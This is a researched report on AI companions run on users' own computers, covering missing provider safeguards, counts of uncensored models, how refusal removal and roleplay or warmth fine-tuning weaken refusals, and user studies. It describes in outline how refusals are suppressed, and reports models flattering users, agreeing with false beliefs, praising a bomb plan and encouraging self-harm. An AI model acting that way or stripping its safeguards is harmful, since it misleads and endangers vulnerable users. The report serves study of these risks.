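# Safety for AI companions that run on the user's own computer

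## What is a locally run companion, and which safeguards does it lack?

An AI companion is a language model that a person returns to for friendship, romance, emotional support or roleplay with a fictional character. Many companions are apps that use a hosted model, which runs on the computers of a company called the provider. The provider receives every message and can intervene before sending each reply. With a locally run companion, the user downloads the model once and runs it on their own computer. After that, conversations need neither a provider nor an internet connection.

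Local use depends on open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses that term for models whose weights anyone can freely download. Weights are the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Anyone with a copy can use and change it without the developer's oversight.

Where a model runs determines who else can act on the conversation. People easily confuse this with whether somebody has altered the model to stop refusing requests. An unaltered model keeps its refusals on a home computer, and some companies host models that refuse very little.

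### One message through a local setup

Suppose a user types "My sister called again" to a companion named Mara. The message first goes to the front-end, which is the chat software. SillyTavern, a free front-end that volunteers have developed since 2023, is typical in being "only an interface". It contains no language model, so the user has to connect it to one.

The front-end combines the new message with a good deal of other text and sends it all as a single request, called the prompt, according to SillyTavern's *Prompts* documentation page. Mara's prompt would open with a general instruction, which by default tells the model to write the character's next reply in a fictional chat. The text of the character card, a shareable file that describes Mara, would come next. Luker's *Character Card Basics*, a guide to another front-end, explains that a card is typically an image file showing the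 character's portrait, and that its contents range from a name and a few lines to a detailed world with sample dialogue. People trade these files, so a stranger may have written Mara's description.

Memory is also text. Chatting does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from earlier conversations, and the front-end must supply the past again with every message. It includes recent messages verbatim and has several ways to bring in older material. SillyTavern's *World Info* describes notes that the software inserts when a keyword appears. For example, the word "sister" could bring in a paragraph about the sister. A creator can embed such notes in a character card. SillyTavern's *Chat Vectorization* describes a search that uses the two latest messages to find related passages in the rest of the chat. A SillyTavern add-on also writes and stores summaries.

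The front-end then sends the finished prompt to a separate program that runs the model. This program has loaded the model's weights into the computer's memory, and it generates the reply one word or word fragment at a time. The front-end displays the reply, saves it to a file on the user's disk and includes it in the next prompt.

The user can rewrite the text at every step, including the instruction, the card, the notes and even Mara's earlier replies. The developers of SillyTavern encourage this because the message history strongly affects a model's style and how it portrays the relationship. They also warn that a new general instruction has only a limited effect once a chat has a long history, so adding a safety instruction at the top may not change an established companion much. One of their sample instructions tells the model that its users are aged 13 to 17 and that its replies should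 suit their age. On a home computer, this instruction doesn't verify anyone's age, and anyone who opens the settings can delete it.

### Weights, refusal and fine-tuning

*Running open LLM models* (mySociety, 2025) describes a model as a big network of connections, in which each weight is a number giving the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers, and when it ends, the numbers are the model. People can copy them like any other file.

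A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports this second stage for two open-weight models, which the company trained to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, not in a list of banned words that a user could find and erase. It therefore comes with the download, but anyone who can change the weights can also change it.

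Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new examples, and the resulting model is also called a fine-tune. Somebody might fine-tune a model to write livelier dialogue or to stay in character for longer. Refusal removal means altering the weights so that the model seldom declines requests. Fine-tuning can also be used for this, and a model changed in either way is called uncensored. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of uncensored models are already publicly available.

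Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that training on harmless and commonly used data can erode a model's safety training. A model fine-tuned purely for better roleplay may therefore refuse less than the model it came from.

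Users don't need to know how to remove safeguards to run a model without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but Tse and colleagues point out that a capable team can strip them once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run like any other model.

### Why size matters

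A model has to fit in the computer's memory to run. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB if each is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), or 4 GB if each is stored in 4 bits. Storing the weights with fewer bits is called quantization. The program also needs working memory for the conversation, and a longer prompt takes more of it.

The program llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers. Its documentation, *quantize*, lists file sizes close to this estimate for three models in Llama 3.1, an open-weight family from Meta. The real files are somewhat larger than estimated because the "4-bit" format keeps some weights at higher precision, averaging about 4.9 bits per weight for the smallest model.

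| Parameters | At 16 bits (arithmetic) | At 4 bits (arithmetic) | Actual "4-bit" file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 4.9 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 43.1 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 202.5 GB | 249.1 GB |

For local use, SillyTavern recommends a graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory. The 4.9 GB file fits on such a card with about 1 GB to spare, but the 16 GB version is far too large. The smaller file also runs faster. In the measurements for llama.cpp, the 8-billion-parameter model generated about 72 tokens (words or word fragments) a second in the 4.9-bit format and about 29 at 16 bits. The smaller format loses some accuracy, and the loss tends to grow as the number of bits falls.

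Developers now do some of the quantization themselves, storing weights in fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. OpenAI trained its two open-weight models with most of their weights stored at about 4.25 bits each, and the smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Tse and colleagues list quantization, fine-tuning and direct editing among the changes that safeguards in the weights have to survive.

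The table also shows that a 70-billion-parameter model is too big for most home graphics cards, even after quantization, and that the largest model is far too big. A user who wants a more capable companion than their own computer can run must use someone else's machine, which gives that person or company some control.

### Four setups

In the first setup, a companion app, one company supplies both the chat software and the model. If it buys the model from another firm, that firm can also filter, suspend and withdraw. In the second, the user installs a front-end on their own computer but connects it to a hosted model, usually through a paid account. The character card and chat files are stored on the user's disk, but the provider receives the complete prompt, including memories, with each message.

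In the third, less familiar setup, the user rents a computer in a data centre, copies a downloaded model onto it and runs it there. The company that owns the computer could in principle inspect it, but its business is renting out computing power, and it normally plays no part in the chat. In the fourth setup, the front-end, card, memory, running program and weights are all on the user's own device.

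| Who can… | Companion app | Front-end at home, hosted model | Downloaded model, rented hardware | Everything on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filter messages | App company | Provider; the user can add a filter | Only the user | Only the user |
| check age | App company | Provider, at sign-up | Hardware company, at sign-up | Nobody |
| detect a crisis | App company | Provider | Nobody, unless the user installs a detector | Nobody, unless the user installs a detector |
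| close an account | App company | Provider | Hardware company, by ending the rental | Nobody; no account exists |
| keep logs | App company | Provider and user | User; the hardware company has rental records | Only the user |
| update the model | App company | Provider | Only the user | Only the user |
| withdraw the model | App company | Provider | Nobody; the user can move the file elsewhere | Nobody |

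Only the setup in the last column is wholly beyond the reach of a provider or any other company, and even there, add-ons can give a company access to the user's text. SillyTavern, for example, offers web search and automatic translation, and a translation service has to receive the text it translates.

The table sets out what each party can do, which may be more than it actually does. SillyTavern's *API Connections*, a guide to the services that the front-end can reach, states that all hosted models filter content to varying degrees, but it lists several services with no filter or no moderation. One keeps no record of prompts by default and charges less to customers who let it keep them. A person who uses such a service may have hardly more protection than someone who runs the model at home.

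A local front-end is therefore poor evidence of a local model. The same copy of SillyTavern can connect to a program on the user's computer or to the hosted models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For newcomers who want to chat immediately, SillyTavern's developers suggest a network of volunteers who lend their graphics cards. This sends the conversation to a stranger's machine. Conversely, someone chatting on a phone may be connected to a model on their home computer, with no company involved.

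An open-weight model does not have to run on the user's own computer. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports Mozilla's finding that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight. Figures for front-end users, or for the popularity of open-weight models, therefore overstate how many people have a companion that no provider can see, though nobody knows by how much.

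### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards in the service

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit how fast people use it, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. For companions, the list would also include an age check at sign-up and a system that looks for signs of suicidal crisis. All of these safeguards belong to the service around the model, so the file that the user downloads contains none of them.

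The file does include the results of the model's training: its refusals, and any habit it has learned of answering distress with care or suggesting outside help. Tse and colleagues write that once weights are public, safety training is "the only mitigation that continues to apply". OpenAI tells people who build on its open-weight models that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

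Even when nobody has tampered with it, a model's training is a weak substitute for a service's safeguards, because the model works only from the text in the prompt. It cannot check a user's age, and it cannot detect that someone has talked to it for nine hours a day all month unless the front-end supplies that information. It may urge a person to call a crisis line, but in an ordinary local chat it cannot alert anyone. A provider can look across many conversations and has staff who can act on what they find.

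Perhaps the most important safeguard a locally run companion lacks is the developer's power to correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done so with its larger open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model, but each user decides whether to install it.

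OpenAI's faulty update also reached people who had not asked for it, whereas a model on a home computer stays the same until its owner changes it. Raffel, in *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, complains that providers frequently retire versions people rely on, and gives this as one reason to move to local models. A provider that can withdraw a dangerous model can also take away a companion someone is attached to. Local companions also offer more privacy, because no company handles the conversations and could leak or sell them, but this means no company can notice when something has gone wrong.

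The missing logs also limit research. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that developers cannot monitor what people ask models that run on the user's own computer, which makes it hard to get a full picture of how people use them. Studies of hosted companions can draw on a provider's records, but researchers studying local ones have to rely on what users choose to tell them and on public traces such as downloads and forum posts.

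Some safeguards used by online services can also run on the user's device. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model's weights, and a front-end can run a guard model, a second model that checks messages for signs of danger. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release, but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. A filter on a home computer therefore protects only users who leave it running.

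## How common are uncensored models, and how differently do they behave?

Nobody can count the companions that run on home computers, but there are public records of the models behind them. People who alter a model usually publish the result on Hugging Face, the dominant model hub, where anyone can upload or download weights. Several researchers have searched it for uncensored models, and their totals differ mainly because they counted different things.

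### Counting the models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a program to search the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 words and word fragments, most of them terms that publishers use to advertise missing safeguards. The program discarded image generators, speech systems and other models that don't write text. By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories (pages of files that usually hold one model each) in 1,303 accounts. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads for these repositories, but had no figure for 837 of them.

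The search found fewer than one in 200 of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. One ordinary model from Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the models in the census combined.

A later, broader search by the security research company 10a Labs, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates and used GPT-5, a hosted model from OpenAI, to sort them into categories. GPT-5 rejected about 30% as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies of such models. The rest held blends of several models or collections of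 training data.

Sokhansanj's census doesn't separate originals from copies, so its 8,608 repositories contain far fewer than 8,608 different models. The account with the most repositories in the census (1,593) is also the one 10a Labs ranks first for republishing other people's work.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, avoided search terms as far as they could. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models, mapped which models descended from which, and used a program to infer from these relationships which others were uncensored. The program identified 11,598 models without safeguards. The researchers tested a random 84 of these and found all of them uncensored, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3 or 4%. But their definition is broader than the one used here, because it includes models that never had any refusals to remove, such as an original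 release by the French company Mistral with more than 19 million downloads.

The newest count, reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), is that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with at least one of three tags that indicate missing safeguards. This is lower than the earlier totals because it counts only those three tags, so it doesn't indicate a decline. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) tracked one type of refusal removal and found that the number of such models listed rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

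| Source | Date of data | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that nobody altered | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | Repositories that match 18 search terms, originals and copies together | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
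| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models with one type of refusal removal | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

### How much the totals can tell

Hugging Face's figure of 43.1 million downloads counts file transfers, and nobody has a way to convert it into a number of users. Someone who tries ten models adds at least ten to the total, and a rented computer that starts afresh each day may download the same file every time. The count also leaves out copies that people get elsewhere. Sokhansanj also cautions against reading downloads as users and treats the figure as a measure of distribution.

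The download counts don't show what kind of computer the models end up on. Sokhansanj found that repositories labelled as quantized (compressed) made up 47.5% of the total but drew only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that most people prefer uncompressed models of around 8 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the same census's finding that the leading republisher, which 10a Labs lists as a source of compressed copies, drew 21.5% of all downloads. Missing labels probably explain the mismatch, since Sokhansanj counted every model without a label as uncompressed.

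The search terms are a bigger problem for anyone interested in companions, because the 18 terms included "roleplay" and "role-play". The census therefore includes models whose publishers describe them as good at roleplay, even if nobody changed how they refuse requests. The article doesn't report how many repositories were included this way. The census also can't show that people make uncensored models for roleplay, because its search terms selected for roleplay models.

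The weak point of the other census is its classifier. 10a Labs used a single pass by GPT-5 and had no human check a sample, so the researchers don't know how many of its decisions were wrong or how many models it missed. Checking a few hundred decisions by hand would have removed much of this uncertainty. Sokhansanj did check GPT-5's decisions by hand and found almost perfect agreement, but the task there was judging whether a reply complied with a request. Sorting repositories by their descriptions may be harder, because many publishers describe their models badly or not at all.

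10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Only 92, or 5.6%, were for sexual roleplay or storytelling. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The company classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

So companionship looks like a minor use, at least among programmers who publish their work. But the number of projects is a poor guide to how many people use uncensored models this way. A general chatbot will play a partner if the user asks, and a front-end such as SillyTavern works with any model, so it may not appear in a search for applications tied to uncensored ones. The 92 projects averaged fewer than four "stars", the site's equivalent of a bookmark, which suggests that most are small personal efforts.

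Some uncensored models also end up in hosted services. Lin and colleagues identified one that reportedly has over 14,000 active users, many of whom pay a monthly fee. These users have a provider, even though the model comes from the same set that home users choose from.

### Why a model survives its own removal

An uncensored model typically starts with weights published by a developer such as Meta or Alibaba. A volunteer alters the weights and uploads the result. Someone else compresses that version into sizes that fit home computers and uploads the files to another account, and from there they spread to other hubs and into applications. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that produce uncensored models and at least 1,011 that republish them, and only 24% of the producers do both.

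Many separate hobbyists produce uncensored models, and 61% of producers have published just one. Republishing is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the 8,164 copies. These accounts don't need any arrangement with the producers because the originals are public. The largest takes requests from the public and has collected about 3,000 discussions about which model to convert next. Companies also use these producers and republishers. One company that sells access to uncensored models commissioned its own from a well-known producer, and volunteers then made 73 copies of it.

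Each copy contains a complete set of weights and works without the original. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain in other people's accounts and in different file formats. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they had identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms. Hubs also can't delete files that people have already downloaded.

The census counted an average of 2.4 copies for every original, but they were unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9. Popular models are therefore likely to stay available if the originals are removed, while an obscure one may have no copy.

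Since the census, one of the three largest republishers, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, which is plausible, though it doesn't say how many do. Removing a large republisher may still make the models less available, since the loss of this one account took away 11% of all the copies in the census, far more than the loss of any producer would have. Action against individual models looks less effective. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face took down a model in early October 2026 that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but the publisher's other "unrestricted" models stayed up.

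### What automation changed

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. Then a free program automated most of the work. 10a Labs counted about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The program accounts for 54% of the originals published in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period after its release, the program accounted for about 180 models a month, or roughly three quarters of the increase. The remaining quarter has some other cause, or comes from publishers who didn't say how they altered their models. Some growth may also have been under way already, which an average over 22 months wouldn't show. Sokhansanj found that monthly output rose steeply in the second half of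 2024, though the rise had slowed by the summer of 2025.

A larger supply of uncensored models doesn't necessarily mean more use. Programmers published about 30 new applications for these models a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the rise began in mid-2025, before the program came out. 10a Labs attributes the rise to a registry that had made such models much easier to install. This makes sense, because a person looking for a companion needs only one model that works, and hundreds of new variants each month add little to that.

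### Do they really refuse less?

Publishers write their own labels, and a model advertised as uncensored may still refuse requests. Sokhansanj therefore tested 20 modified models from the census against five unmodified models from the original developers. A script chose the 20 to cover the main model families, favoring large, recent models that a powerful home computer could still run.

Each model received 50 prompts, which another model, DeepSeek R1, had drafted and Sokhansanj had revised by hand. Nearly all were direct requests with no attempt to trick the model, such as for a script to defraud elderly people or an argument that the Holocaust never happened. GPT-5 classified replies as compliance if they gave the user all or part of what the prompt asked for, and classified garbled text as refusal. Sokhansanj also classified 300 of the replies by hand, and GPT-5's compliance labels matched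 Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of them.

The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier preprint of the same article. The gap was wider for requests for harmful instructions, where compliance rose from almost zero to over 75%, and narrowest for requests for racist or sexist material. Neither size nor quantization made a consistent difference. The second most compliant model was quantized, and a model with 14 billion parameters complied more often than several models more than twice its size.

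The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the 80% is not a rate of dangerous help. Nearly half of the prompts concern matters that Chinese law regulates, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few users elsewhere would call unsafe. The unmodified models also varied a good deal. One complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

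Judging by their names, all 20 models have at least 14 billion parameters. The most common size in the census was about 8 billion, which suits an ordinary graphics card, so the test left out the models that home users are most likely to run. The two groups also come from partly different model families, so some of the gap between them may reflect those families rather than the alteration.

Comparing a model with itself before and after refusal removal avoids that last problem. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5% after refusal removal. Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, it complied with every harmful request in one series of tests. How much an altered model refuses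 depends on the model, the method and the questions, but altered models refused less in all of these comparisons.

### Why refusal can go while ability stays

Models learn to refuse in a training stage much smaller than the one that teaches them language, facts and reasoning, and refusal seems to be fairly separate from their other abilities. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. In many models, these numbers shift in much the same way before a refusal, whatever the subject. Suppressing that shift prevents most refusals and leaves the rest of the calculation nearly intact.

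*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in all six open-weight models tested. Suppressing it in two of them cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 12% in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 87% to 2% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Suppressing a random pattern of the same strength changed almost nothing. The paper also cites evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An uncensored model may therefore still contain the information that a request is dangerous, even though that information no longer leads to a refusal.

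Tests of general ability support this. In the study of criminal courts, the altered model's scores for knowledge, common sense and following instructions changed by at most one point. The study also shows a legitimate reason to remove refusals. Court documents describe violence and abuse, and a model that tones down these descriptions is making an error. The original model toned them down in 12.3% of its summaries, and the altered model did so in 3.7%.

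One score did drop, however. On a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the altered model lost 7.1 points.

### Side effects of refusal removal

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of "abliteration", a nickname for one kind of refusal removal, in a task where refusal could play no part. Fafuła took one Qwen model and one from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, and had each original and its altered version predict from a fixed set of briefings whether a share's price would rise or fall over the coming week. Each of the four models made five attempts at each prediction for 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The originals never refused, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of the alteration.

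The altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when the prompt told them to criticise their own decision, with Qwen's rate falling from 3.5 per hundred words to 1.3. Stated confidence went up in Qwen and very slightly down in Gemma. The same kind of alteration can therefore change two models in opposite ways, and the effect on one could not have been predicted from the effect on the other.

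Fafuła registered only the prediction about optimism in advance, and the experiment confirmed it. The result about doubt words is more tentative because the list of words dates from after the experiment. The experiment also dealt with share prices, so its results may not apply to companionship. Still, if a companion became a little more upbeat and a little less likely to voice doubt, that would matter to someone describing a reckless plan, and a test of refusals would not detect the change.

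Some anecdotal evidence supports the worry. A terrorism researcher who demonstrates altered models told NPR that some of them have a "bubbly persona" and praise a user's plan to build a bomb. He was most concerned about the effect of such encouragement on a person with no other social contact. He was describing his impressions and gave no measurements.

Fafuła also found that one of the altered models came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła had to discard the results and start again. Someone who downloaded such a model to use as a companion would see only that it behaved oddly, and could not tell whether the cause was refusal removal, compression or a bad file.

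### Roleplay training that weakens refusal by accident

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much less often a model refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning aimed only at better roleplay. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately for each of 95 characters, then gave every version a standard set of harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, while the fine-tuned versions refused 74.8% on average.

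The refusal rate depended heavily on the character. The model that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer from a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of the requests, while the one that played Queen Catherine refused 94.0%. Training a model to talk like a villain seems to make it refuse less often. This matters for companions because dark characters are an ordinary part of fiction, and someone who downloads one has not necessarily asked for a model that will help with anything.

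Refusal rates fell less in other model families. In a smaller trial with ten characters, the rate fell from 99.0% to 88.2% for a Qwen model and from 99.4% to 93.1% for a Gemma model, compared with a fall to 76.4% for Llama. All three models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the results apply to the sizes that people run at home but may not hold for larger ones. The researchers also devised a training method that prevented much of the decline, but a hobbyist would have to know about it and choose to use it.

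Instructions alone can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues added unsafe guidelines to the Llama model's general instruction without changing its weights, its refusal rate on another set of requests fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. On a home computer, the user or whoever wrote the character card can put anything in that instruction, so an unmodified model with a badly written card may refuse less often than a fine-tuned model with a mild card.

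Companionship involves warmth as well as roleplay. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, four of them open-weight, on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound more caring. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'.

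The gap grew when the questions resembled what a person might say to a companion. It reached 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', mostly because they agreed with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Fine-tuning two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style did not cause a similar rise in errors, so the warmth appears to be responsible.

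Yet the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a test like Sokhansanj's would have rated them safe. In a companion, their failing may matter more than complying with harmful requests, because most users never ask how to make drugs, but many will at some point be sad and mistaken about something.

### Suicidal statements and delusions

Refusing to discuss suicide can harm the person who brings it up, so a companion that never refuses may not be worse in a crisis. The best evidence comes from the same experiments by Goel and colleagues. They gave models real social media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, many of them from a Reddit support forum. They then suppressed refusal in Phi-4-mini and Llama and compared the replies. Another model checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure, giving false information or agreeing uncritically.

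| Replies to posts from the support forum | Phi-4-mini, normal | Phi-4-mini, refusal suppressed | Llama, normal | Llama, refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or deflected | 35.3% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 0.3% |
| Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8% | 38.4% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Had at least one fault | 44.7% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 71.9% |

With refusal suppressed, the models engaged with more people but did it badly. In six comparisons, covering two models on each of three collections of posts, faulty replies became more common in five and stayed level in the sixth. Part of the increase may be because a full reply contains more to find fault with than a short refusal. But that can't explain why, in all six comparisons, fewer replies named the risk.

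The percentages are not typical, because the researchers chose posts that the models tended to refuse. They also suppressed refusal only while the model was running, and didn't test any of the uncensored models that people download. Each test consisted of one post and one reply.

The study's results were more hopeful when the researchers added a response protocol, written with clinicians, to the prompt. Fewer than 3% of the replies to the forum posts then had a fault, and refusals almost disappeared. The models evidently could respond well but needed to be told how. The researchers tried the protocol only on models with their refusals intact, so we don't know whether it would improve an uncensored model's replies. This would be useful to test, since any front-end could add the protocol to its prompts.

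There is even less evidence about delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how often chatbots flatter users and feed delusional ideas, but its comparison of flattery covers only developers' own releases. Scores for how often a model attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas ranged from 2.1 for a small OpenAI model to 54.5 for one of Google's. An open-weight Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, about the size that people run at home, scored a fairly low 10.5. Unaltered models vary too much for anyone to safely guess how an altered one would score.

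No published study appears to have tested downloaded uncensored models on suicidal statements, delusions or flattery. Existing tests of altered models use isolated prompts, most of them requests that a typical companion user would never make. A companion also responds to a long shared history, including its own earlier replies, and nobody has measured whether a slight tendency to agree grows over months under these conditions.

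## Who uses local roleplay software, and for what?

Researchers have no provider records of who uses local companions, so they have looked for users on a hobbyist forum, on servers that owners left unsecured, in a marketplace for hosted models and in a few surveys. All of these sources miss people who download a model, chat with it offline and tell nobody.

### What hobbyists say they want

The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA is for people who run and adapt open-weight models on their own machines. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, written between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, picked the most discussed ones from relevant topics, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

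Members wanted control and reliability. A provider can change a hosted model without warning, and one member said such a change had broken their work. They also wanted privacy. One objected to sending personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information off other people's computers. Cost was another reason, since someone who already owns the hardware can experiment for little more than the price of electricity.

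Many members resented the safety filters of commercial models, which they called "paternalistic". They preferred to set their own standards and used uncensored models for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic roleplay. They defended erotic roleplay as an outlet and a safer alternative to conventional pornography, but the study did not test these claims.

These results are good evidence that the motives exist, but they don't reliably show how common they are. Only 55 of the 134 posts came from topics about openness and reasons for adopting these models, and the rest were about how members build things together. One researcher did all the coding. The paper also describes its sample as 124 posts with 14,813 comments and doesn't explain the difference. The larger comment count may include every comment on the chosen posts, but that wouldn't explain the ten missing posts.

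The forum also attracts people who want to discuss hardware, file formats and test scores, and someone with a settled companion may have no reason to join. Members complained of a "sharp learning curve", so those who stayed had more patience or skill than most. The sample ends in January 2025, before the rise in new applications for uncensored models and before the program that automated refusal removal. People who have arrived since may have less technical knowledge and different motives.

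*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 163 people who said they ran a chatbot locally. Of these, 41 used only a local chatbot and 122 also used hosted services. Respondents could select more than one reason for local use.

| Reason for local use | Only local (41 people) | Local and hosted (122 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 54% | 59% |
| Privacy | 54% | 50% |
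| Performance | 44% | 36% |
| Price | 24% | 33% |
| Other | 2% | 6% |

The survey did not list freedom from filters as an answer, and few people ticked "other". This may mean that filters matter less to ordinary local users than to members of r/LocalLLaMA, though respondents tend to choose from the listed answers. The survey covered chatbots in general and did not ask whether the local chatbot was a companion.

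Some survey respondents may not have run a local model. In the screening round of 1,993 people, 36% of those who used hosted services said they also had a local chatbot. In South Africa the figure was 60%. These figures seem far too high for software that hobbyists describe as hard to install. Some respondents probably counted a phone app that connects to a hosted model. However, people in countries with slower internet were more likely to report local use, which would make sense if they needed a chatbot that works offline.

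### What people typed into exposed servers

What people tell a researcher may differ from what they type in private. The security company UpGuard (2025) could see some private prompts on servers exposed to the internet. Someone who runs a model at home may set it up as a server to reach it from a phone or another computer, and a common configuration mistake lets anyone connect. In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 exposed servers at any one time that used llama.cpp, the program described earlier. On 117 of them, a stranger could read the latest prompt.

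| What the server displayed | Servers |
|---|---|
| A standard physics question for testing models | 50 |
| No prompt | 44 |
| Long erotic roleplay | 3 |
| Anything else, such as quizzes or public documents (by subtraction) | 20 |

Most of the owners had apparently tried a model once or left it idle. The three roleplay servers had by far the longest prompts, and UpGuard thought only these might be in regular use. This fits the idea that roleplay keeps people using a local model after the novelty wears off, but three servers is a very small sample.

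Two of the three changed often, so UpGuard read their prompts once a minute for 24 hours. It collected 952 distinct messages and sorted them into 108 scenarios, the largest of which had 150 messages. Five of the scenarios were sexual and involved fictional children. A later section covers the law on such text.

Five of UpGuard's 108 scenarios, or 4.6%, sexualised children, but this can't be taken as the share of all local roleplay that does so, because all 108 came from two servers. If they had been drawn at random from everything that local users write, the true share would probably lie between 2% and 10%. Two other servers might have produced no such scenarios, or fifty. A person who writes one may well write several, so the five could have come from five people or from one, and UpGuard had no way to tell.

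The percentage also depends on whether one counts scenarios or servers. UpGuard reports that both servers it watched for a day generated text of this kind. The same finding can therefore be reported as 4.6% of the scenarios, all of the watched servers, or under 2% of the servers that displayed prompts, but none of these is a percentage of people.

The two servers were not typical either. All three roleplay servers ran models with about 70 billion parameters, too big for most home graphics cards, so their owners had unusually powerful equipment or rented it. The two busy servers averaged more than 50 scenarios each in a single day. One enthusiast could do that by switching constantly between characters, but it seems more likely that several people shared each server. In that case, each owner was a small provider who could read and stop the conversations, and the users did not have local companions.

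UpGuard's method also adds some error. It told scenarios apart by the first 100 characters of the prompt, so it would have counted different stories with the same opening as one, and counted a story again if its opening was edited. It would also have missed any message that appeared and disappeared between readings. The study does establish that some people use open-weight models for sexual roleplay about children. Someone with a secured server, or no server, could do the same without anyone knowing.

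### Roleplay on hosted models

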